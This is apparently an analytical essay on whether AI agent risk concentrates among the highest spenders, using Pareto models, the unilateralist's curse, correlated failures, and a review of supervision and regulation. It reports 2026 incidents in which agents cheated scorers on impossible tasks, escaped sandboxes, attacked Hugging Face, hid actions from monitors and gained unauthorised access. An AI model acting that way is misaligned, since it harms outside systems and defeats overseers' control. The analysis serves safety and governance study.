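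About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and most or all of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. This suggests that the model's training, rather than its size, was a cause. But OpenAI has not said how many of the original agents used each model, so its 95% share could partly reflect more runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

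Poor containment allowed the agents to reach a real company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had known since late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Proper isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have had a reason to cheat. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

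That reason came largely from the test itself. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. For impossible tasks, s in the formula for cheating was zero, so more time could not produce an honest pass. Wijk and colleagues conclude that these tasks drove the agents to search widely for ways to fool the scorer.

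The incident therefore only partly supports premise 3. Long runs gave persistent agents time to turn a search for a cheat into an ambitious joint attack, but the agents could do this only because OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and left them a way to cooperate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its planned remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and none of these headings is about limiting agents' effort.

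The attack did not require an extraordinary budget either. An agent running for three days at Erdil's estimated rate would use about 300 million tokens, which would cost around $170 at Ramp's October price. At that rate, 1,200 agents would cost roughly $200,000. The estimate is crude because OpenAI withheld details of the agents' budgets, and it leaves out the thousands of other agents that OpenAI launched. Even so, many large firms could afford a similar experiment.

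### Checking the work and stopping early

Extra effort can also make an agent safer if the agent uses it to check its work, but agents check much better when they have outside information. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. On the medical questions in HealthBench, models without feedback sometimes reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

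*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found a similar weakness in coding agents, which corrected small mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandoned a wrong idea about what was causing a bug. The study therefore tested judging each run after a limited number of steps to pick out the promising ones early. With one model, judging only the first 20 steps gave slightly better results than the best method that waited for complete runs, and used 85% fewer tokens. On such tasks, a deployer with money to spare may gain more from improving the judging than from letting every agent run longer.

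But a judge is another proxy, and agents can try to deceive it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to fool a judge that didn't exist. Checking can also cost more than the original work. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits to examine roughly 1,300 records, or about $300 each, while running one of the agents for three days cost perhaps $170. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and those agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time.

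Another reply to premise 3 is that much of an agent's extra effort achieves nothing, good or bad. An agent that keeps re-editing the same files, as in the expensive runs that Bai and colleagues recorded, wastes money but is probably harmless. But the study measured accuracy rather than cheating, and an agent can become more deceptive without becoming more accurate. It also tested models from 2025, and AISI's results suggest that newer models make better use of large budgets.

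A model trained to stop at a good enough result might never use most of a large budget. Models already differ in how readily they give up. In a study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on the problems that every model failed, while Kimi-K2 used about two million. Training might widen such differences, but agents would also need to detect when continuing is pointless. When models in the same study predicted how many tokens a task would take, their estimates were too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual numbers.

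Stopping when a result is good enough also fails as a safeguard if no honest result meets the standard. An agent given an impossible pass-or-fail task can satisfy its goal only by cheating, unless it was also trained to report failure. Deployers with very valuable tasks also have the most reason to switch off early stopping. OpenAI wrote in its report on the attack that its internal model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Early stopping is therefore more likely to protect ordinary users than the deployers who can pay for the longest runs.

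## How much of the total risk lies with the highest spenders

Premise 4 holds that the total risk depends more on the few largest efforts than on the typical one. To test it, take every deployment of an AI agent, multiply the chance p of a serious failure by the size h of the harm it would cause, and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose every serious failure is an equally bad catastrophe, so h is always 1. Suppose also that a million ordinary deployments each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, and a hundred very large deployments each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The ordinary deployments contribute a total of 0.001 expected catastrophes, and the large ones contribute 0.01. The large deployments therefore account for 91% of the risk, although they make up only 0.01% of deployments.

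The median deployment has a one-in-a-billion risk. If the hundred large deployments became a hundred times as dangerous, the median would stay the same while the total risk rose from 0.011 to about 1. Ordinary deployments could still contribute most of the total if there were enough of them. With 100 million instead of a million, they would contribute 0.1, ten times as much as the hundred large ones at their original risk. Premise 4 therefore depends on how many deployments there are at each level of effort, and on how fast risk rises with effort.

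### The top 1%'s share of the risk

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of very unequal quantities. If m is the smallest effort anyone makes, the fraction of deployments with an effort above x is

(x/m)^(−α)

A lower α means greater inequality. Suppose also that the risk from a deployment, meaning its chance of failure times the size of the harm, is proportional to x^b. If b is 0, effort doesn't affect risk. Doubling the effort doubles the risk if b is 1 and quadruples it if b is 2.

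The share of the risk carried by the top fraction q of deployments follows in four steps:

1. The top fraction q begins at the effort t for which (t/m)^(−α) = q, so t = m·q^(−1/α).
2. The density of deployments at effort x is proportional to x^(−α−1). Multiplying by the risk of each gives x^(b−α−1).
3. If b is less than α, adding up the risk from t upwards gives t^(b−α)/(α − b), times a constant. Adding it up from m gives m^(b−α)/(α − b), times the same constant.
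4. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (t/m)^(b−α), which equals q^(1 − b/α).

The case b = 1 gives the top fraction's share of effort itself. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives that case to calculate how much of a country's wealth the richest people hold. (Its exponent is one higher than the α used here.)

We can estimate α from the same case. If 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending, as Kharazian reports for OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, then 0.01^(1 − 1/α) = 0.8 and α is about 1.05. Spending appears even more unequal in Anthropic's own accounts, where about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 and about 250 paid at least $10 million. Raising the threshold a hundredfold cut the number of customers only 48-fold, which gives an α of about 0.84.

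| b | Top 1%'s share of risk, α = 1.05 | Top 1%'s share of risk, α = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 61% |
| 1 | 80% | Depends on the largest deployers |

For the top 1% to carry half of the risk, b must be about 0.89 if α is 1.05, and about 0.71 if α is 0.84. So the premise can hold even if risk rises more slowly than effort, but not if it rises much more slowly.

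When b is at least α, the sum in step 3 grows without limit because each tenfold increase in effort adds at least as much risk as the one before. The total risk for a real population is still finite, but it depends mostly on the few largest efforts. If b is 2 and α is 1.05, the second-largest effort is typically about half as large as the largest and accounts for about a quarter as much risk. The largest effort then accounts for more than half of the total risk, whether there are a thousand deployments or a million.

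All these figures are only an illustration, because they treat a firm's spending as effort on a single task. Suppose instead that every firm spends its money on separate one-dollar tasks, each with the same small risk. A firm's risk would then be proportional to its spending, and the top 1% of firms would account for 80% of the total, even though none of their runs was unusual. Premise 4 would be false, because the risk would come from ordinary runs, and testing a typical run would measure it accurately. The model supports the premise only if large spenders also put a lot of effort into individual tasks, and nobody has published the distribution of effort per task.

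The shape of the distribution of effort is uncertain too. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that for some, possibly including the sizes of forest fires, very large values are rarer than a power law predicts. The same must be true of effort above some level, because nobody can use more compute than exists.

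### What could fix b

The value of b probably differs between dangers and changes as effort grows. A chance cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually stop rising. In the earlier example, one answer in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the score. The chance of selecting such an answer rises in proportion to the number of answers drawn, so b is about 1 until that number approaches 100,000, and falls to 0 beyond it. For cheating on tasks that the agent can also solve honestly, b is close to 0 after the first few attempts.

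Hacking falls between these cases. In AISI's illustration, where success rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, b averages about 0.56. The first doubling of the budget roughly doubles the success rate, while the last raises it by about a fifth. If harm followed the same pattern, the top 1% of spenders would account for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the risk.

The size of the harm can also grow with effort, and its exponent adds to the exponent for the chance of success. If an agent with a hundred times the budget is ten times as likely to break into a network, and damages ten times as many computers when it succeeds, each exponent is 0.5 and b is 1. Some dangerous tasks also have a minimum cost, like AISI's simulated network attack. If only the top 1% can afford the minimum, they account for all of the risk from that task, however slowly it rises with further spending.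 Closer supervision of expensive runs, discussed in "Whether the highest spenders are better supervised", would lower b.

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can choose between one large run and many small ones. In his essay for Forethought, Ord calculates that using 100 times as much inference on each task leaves enough compute for only 1% as many tasks. Splitting one run into 100 equal runs multiplies the total risk by 100^(1−b). Together, the small runs are ten times as dangerous as the single run if b is 0.5, and a tenth as dangerous if b is 1.5. So even in the richest laboratory, putting all the compute into one run is more dangerous than splitting it only if b is above 1.

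### Many small harms and one irreversible harm

Agents mistakenly delete files or pay the wrong refunds often enough for people to count the failures. Deployers can compensate the victims, and developers can correct the fault. The expected total is therefore a good forecast of the actual damage, and a large random sample of deployments gives a reasonable estimate of that total.

An irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, so the important quantity is the chance that it ever happens. If S is the expected number of catastrophes and deployments fail independently, that chance is about 1 − e^(−S). In the opening example, S is 0.011, so the chance is about 1.1%. If the same deployments ran every year for 50 years, the chance would rise to about 42%. Removing the million ordinary deployments would lower that to 39%, while removing the hundred large ones would lower it to 5%.

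After five years of these deployments, there would be a 95% chance that no catastrophe had happened, so a good safety record would give little warning.

Small accidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. The data on 119 wars in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, measured by the share of the combatants' populations killed in battle, fit a distribution with no finite average. A single very large war could completely change the average calculated from the wars so far. If harms from AI agents follow a similar distribution, the average harm from past incidents is a poor estimate of the expected harm from future ones, even when b is low.

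### The unilateralist's curse

High prices limit how many deployers can attempt a dangerous task. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why that number matters even when everybody means well. When several people could each take a harmful step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall, whoever overestimates its value the most is likely to go ahead, and one person is enough to cause the harm. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, imported some from England, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

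In the mathematical version, the step has a true value V, and each of N people sees V plus an independent random error. Write F(d) for the chance that an error is below d. If V is negative, each person correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

When the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

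*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* treats high prices as a partial remedy, and the benefit can be large. If 1,000 deployers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If high prices exclude all but five, it falls to 0.5%. But those five have much bigger budgets, and if that makes each of them 200 times as likely to cause a disaster, the chance is 67%, slightly higher than it was without the high prices.

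In the Pareto model, the number of deployers who can afford an effort x falls as x^(−α), while the risk from each rises as x^b. Their combined risk therefore changes as x^(b−α), which grows with x only if b is greater than α. Suppose that α is 1.05 and a rise in prices limits a dangerous task to deployers who can afford 100 times the effort. If b is 0.5, the total risk falls to about 8% of its former level. If b is 1.5, it becomes about eight times as high. The main disagreement between the objection and the January 2025 post is therefore whether b is greater than α.

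A small group can also coordinate more easily. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone share their information, hold a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of their examples, each of four people should act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Five laboratories could organise a vote on a dangerous experiment far more easily than 50,000 firms could. But the model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. A laboratory racing its rivals has a private reason to go ahead, and might ignore the vote.

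Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm because years of testing follow. He expects the curse to be most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he counted future AI as all three. He also thinks large technology companies need to take more care than small ones, because they can spread a popular but harmful product so widely that governments are unlikely to remove it. This is a reason to worry about the largest deployers regardless of how much effort they put into one task.

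*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that acting alone is mostly good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the majority would not clearly have improved history, since dissidents and whistleblowers often turned out to be right. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The dispute matters here because high prices exclude useful efforts as well as reckless ones. An independent researcher may be unable to pay for a very long run that could find a dangerous flaw.

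### Many cheap copies can fail together

Cheap agents may be more dangerous than their individual risks suggest, because copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about 100 fail every day. If they always fail together, all million fail about once every 27 years, and none fail on other days.

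The average is 100 failures a day in both cases, so shared flaws don't change the expected harm if a million simultaneous failures do exactly a million times the damage of one. They could easily do more. When one hospital's scheduling agent breaks down, staff can send patients elsewhere, which is impossible if every hospital's agent breaks down on the same morning.

The sum of expected harms then needs a separate term for the whole group failing together. If the million ordinary deployments in the opening example had a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that led to a catastrophe, that term would be 0.01. Those deployments would then add as much risk as the hundred largest efforts.

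Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents, the variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a ρ of 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions. Ten such copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the formula a million would be worth less than 1.5. Ten agents on different models did a little better, at about 2.2.

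Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the analysis accounted for which models came from the same company.

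In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for pairs of models whose failures were more independent. They used file compression to measure how much structure two models' answers to open-ended questions shared, then tested the same models on other questions. The pairs that shared the least structure still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but their excess agreement was about half that of the pairs that shared the most. A firm that runs a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it would if the two models failed independently.

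Customers increase the exposure by concentrating their spending on a few models. Kharazian reports that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. A flaw in any one of them could affect thousands of firms. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse" and adds that agreement among the agents can make a shared mistake look reliable.

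Ross and colleagues simulated a financial market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, then changed the true value of the asset twice. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of language models grew. The researchers then told every model in a commentary that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Mispricing rose with the models' share and reached five to seven times the baseline when models made up the whole market.

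These results don't establish that cheap agents could cause a catastrophe together. Giving the same wrong answer on a test is much less serious than taking the same harmful action at the same moment. The market simulation also gave every agent the same false information, so the shared error was part of the design. Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields would behave similarly. Shared flaws also have one advantage, since a developer who finds one in a single copy can correct it in all of them.

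Correlated failure still weakens premise 4, because a large part of the risk could lie with ordinary deployments. But it doesn't support relying on the median budget, because the harm from a shared flaw depends on how many copies are running and what they control, and every copy could fail while spending only a few cents.

### How soon a top budget becomes ordinary

If the price of equal effort falls by a factor r each year, a deployer whose budget stays the same can match an effort that now costs G times as much after

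log G / log r years

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* assumed in January 2025 that costs would fall tenfold a year. At that rate, the 625-fold gap between Ramp's top 1% and its median firm would close in about 2.8 years. Ord's essay for Forethought uses a slower rate, about fourfold a year, for the cost of training a model of fixed ability. The table applies both rates to the cost of running such a model.

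| Present gap in effort | Years to close at tenfold a year | Years to close at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 625 (Ramp's top 1% and median firm) | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 (Ord's example of a few important tasks) | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 million (Ord's example of internal use) | 6.0 | 10.0 |

It is hard to tell from recent price data how fast the price of equal effort is falling. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month, which would be a 17-fold fall over a year if it continued. But that average covers models of different ability, and one month is too short to establish a yearly rate. As Ord pointed out, prices must also stop falling at some level, so the longer-term estimates are especially uncertain.

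If a danger depends on a fixed amount of effort, such as the number of tokens needed to break into a particular kind of network, falling prices spread it from the richest deployers to everyone else. With α at 1.05, each tenfold fall in price lets about 11 times as many deployers afford the task, so the protection that high prices give against the unilateralist's curse disappears within a few years. A safety claim based on today's median budget would therefore go out of date. Tests at today's highest budgets would show what ordinary customers will soon be able to do.

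The delay still has some value, because rich defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before poorer attackers can afford to look for them. If every deployer keeps the same budget, falling token prices would leave the richest as far ahead as they are now in a contest for a patent or a military secret. A firm that spends 625 times as much as the median could still buy 625 times the effort.

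## Whether the highest spenders are better supervised

Supervision might restrain the highest-spending deployers even if no budget does. The richest deployers are few and well known, and they employ many of the people who understand AI agents best. A serious accident could also bring them lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. On this view, supervision restrains the highest spenders as a budget limit restrains everyone else, so the largest efforts need not carry most of the risk, and premise 4 fails. This is the best reply to the objection, and the events of 2026 tested it, at least for the laboratories.

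### What supervision would have to achieve

Supervision means that people or software watch an agent's actions and can stop it. It is more precise than a cap, because a supervisor can stop a cheap run that is doing harm and let an expensive, harmless one continue. But a supervisor has to recognise misbehaviour in time to stop it, which a cap does not need to do to take effect.

How effective supervision must be depends on b, the exponent that describes how fast risk rises with effort. If b is 0.5, a run with 625 times the usual effort carries 25 times the usual risk, and supervision must prevent 96% of failures to bring the risk back to the usual level. If b is 1, the run carries 625 times the usual risk, and supervision must prevent 99.84% of failures. For Ord's example of an internal run at a million times the usual effort, the required percentages are 99.9% and 99.9999%.

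This standard is strict, because very large runs are so rare that each could carry more risk than an ordinary run without large runs making up most of the total risk. Still, supervisors must prevent a larger share of failures in large runs than in small ones. If they prevent nine in ten failures in runs of every size, the total risk falls tenfold, but the highest spenders' share of it stays the same.

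A deployer who spends $1 million on a run can afford another $100,000 to check it, but people can't read the whole record. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for work that takes a person a week. One billion tokens is about 750 million words, or 25 years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, as it must at Anthropic, which screens more than a billion agent actions a month. People then see mainly what the software flags, so they can also miss an agent that gets past the software.

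### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that could work on very long tasks. In August, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain an agent (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the rate Brockman gave in his testimony, OpenAI spends about $1.5 billion on compute in 11 days, although the pause can't have idled all of that compute.

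On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence for the reply, because two laboratories in a close race gave up time and probably revenue, apparently without a legal order. But OpenAI's August and September pauses both came after an agent had escaped, so they show that a laboratory can stop its agents but not that it can contain them. Shelving a release also protects only customers, since staff may still use the model inside the laboratory.

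Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is limited reassurance, because an agent with a very large budget has time to look for a harder route.

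The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already found an exploit during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the outside reviewers that it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

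Detection can also take months. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government in September. The case was one of several that emerged after the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Supervisors can't stop an intrusion they learn about some two months later, though a budget limit might not have protected the portal either, since an agent can open the wrong files within minutes.

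On 16 November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Some of them allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). An agent with that access might be able to switch off the software that monitors it.

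No court has tested these claims. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs OpenAI examined, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity broadly since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), objected that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. That may be a fair defence of OpenAI, but it counts against the reply by suggesting that the whole industry has trouble controlling its agents.

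### How the law treats internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that it is often unclear whether American and European rules cover internal deployment. Assessments at fixed times can also miss changes in a system that its developer modifies every day. Regulators depend on the developer for nearly all their information, because internal use produces no customer complaints, press reviews or outside research.

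The EU AI Act applies when someone puts an AI system "into service", which the Act defines to include supply "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as covering a laboratory that runs its own system in the EU. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, but they argue that a company can't claim this exemption when it uses agents to speed up commercial model development. A laboratory that runs its agents only in the United States may fall outside this part of the Act.

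The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which most agents run on, are less certain to apply, because they begin when a developer places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that its research agents qualify, but a regulator could reply that next year's product depends on them.

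California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must review these assessments when they decide to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

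| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years |
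| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None |

A very large run could begin and end between two quarterly summaries. The state also receives the company's account of the risk without the test results behind it. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends on compute in ten minutes. California's lawsuit relies on general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition that long predate SB 53.

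The state may also struggle to get the information it asks for. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta's complaint describes the company's answers to his subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

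Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits in 2028. Auditors could examine evidence that California and New York now take largely on trust, but AI may change a lot in the two years before the audits begin. At the federal level, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators demand a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its ban on deploying non-compliant systems applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years without anyone outside finding out.

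Under most of these laws, whether a company is regulated depends on the computing power used to train its models or on its revenue. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laboratories that worry Ord would meet both tests. But a laboratory that puts a million times the usual effort into one task crosses no new threshold, because it is still the same company running the same model.

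The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest among existing rules to one based on effort. It lists an increase in inference compute among the changes that can require a developer to update its report on a model. However, the developer decides whether an increase is large enough to undermine its earlier safety argument, so it could raise inference compute in small steps and call each one immaterial.

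### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model are not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release. Those risks depend partly on matters such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent, which only someone inside can check.

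Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised on 12 September to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise for his company. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further so far. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have offices, company computers and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Boero's *Six évaluateurs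 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

Those limits did not apply to METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, described the study as separate from the embedded programme, so the study doesn't show how the new terms will work in practice.

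OpenAI announced its own programme on the day California sued. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, including during internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the company's monitoring.
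- Transluce is spending six weeks on the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics argue that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no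 standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers will at least know when something is missing.

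Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will be less likely to point an evaluator to a problem.

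Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free access and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consultancy, and expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could pay for far more checking than a small nonprofit can do. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a quarrel with a leading developer.

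Supervision of the laboratories has improved a good deal since April 2025, when Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". It still doesn't replace a budget limit, because the known failures are too frequent for anyone to claim that supervisors prevent 99% of them, and most outside checks depend on the laboratory's consent. None of the four assessments, as OpenAI describes them, covers how much compute it spends on a single task. An evaluator with Anthropic's terms could probably find that out, and premise 2 would be much easier to test if a company published the figure.

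### Secret and military use

Governments can exempt themselves from the rules they write. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs them. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers need not treat harm from lawful federal operations as a catastrophic risk under that law.

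In the United States, congressional committees and inspectors general can also examine secret programmes, and Congress has to approve the funding. But Congress funds whole programmes, so a committee may never learn how much effort went into any one task. Its members would need technical staff with the right clearances to judge whether an agent had behaved as intended.

The laboratory that built the model could also act as a check, since it can see how a government uses the model on the laboratory's own servers. It can see little or nothing of a model's use on a classified network unless the government lets cleared employees in. If a government directed the laboratory, as Ord fears, the laboratory could not supervise it. Stix and colleagues also consider that AI companies might merge with government projects, and they expect many of the same dangers to remain. The merged organisation would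 own the model, pay for its effort and decide who could inspect it.

Governments have reasons to supervise their agents carefully. An agent that attacks the wrong network could start a diplomatic crisis or reveal a secret weapon. Militaries also have long experience of controlling dangerous equipment through strict chains of command. But outsiders can't tell how well such supervision works for AI agents, so anyone arguing that these agents are safe can't rely on it in place of a budget limit.

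### What providers can see and stop

A large firm that buys its model from a laboratory is easier to supervise. Kwon and Casper describe outside access as metered and logged, with limited permissions and safeguards that laboratories often relax for their own staff. The provider counts tokens for billing, so it can measure effort directly. It can slow an account down, refuse dangerous requests or cut the customer off, and it could set its own budget limit.

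The biggest accounts are also few enough for individual attention. About 250 customers paid Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September. Assigning one full-time employee to each customer would take less than 5% of the company's staff.

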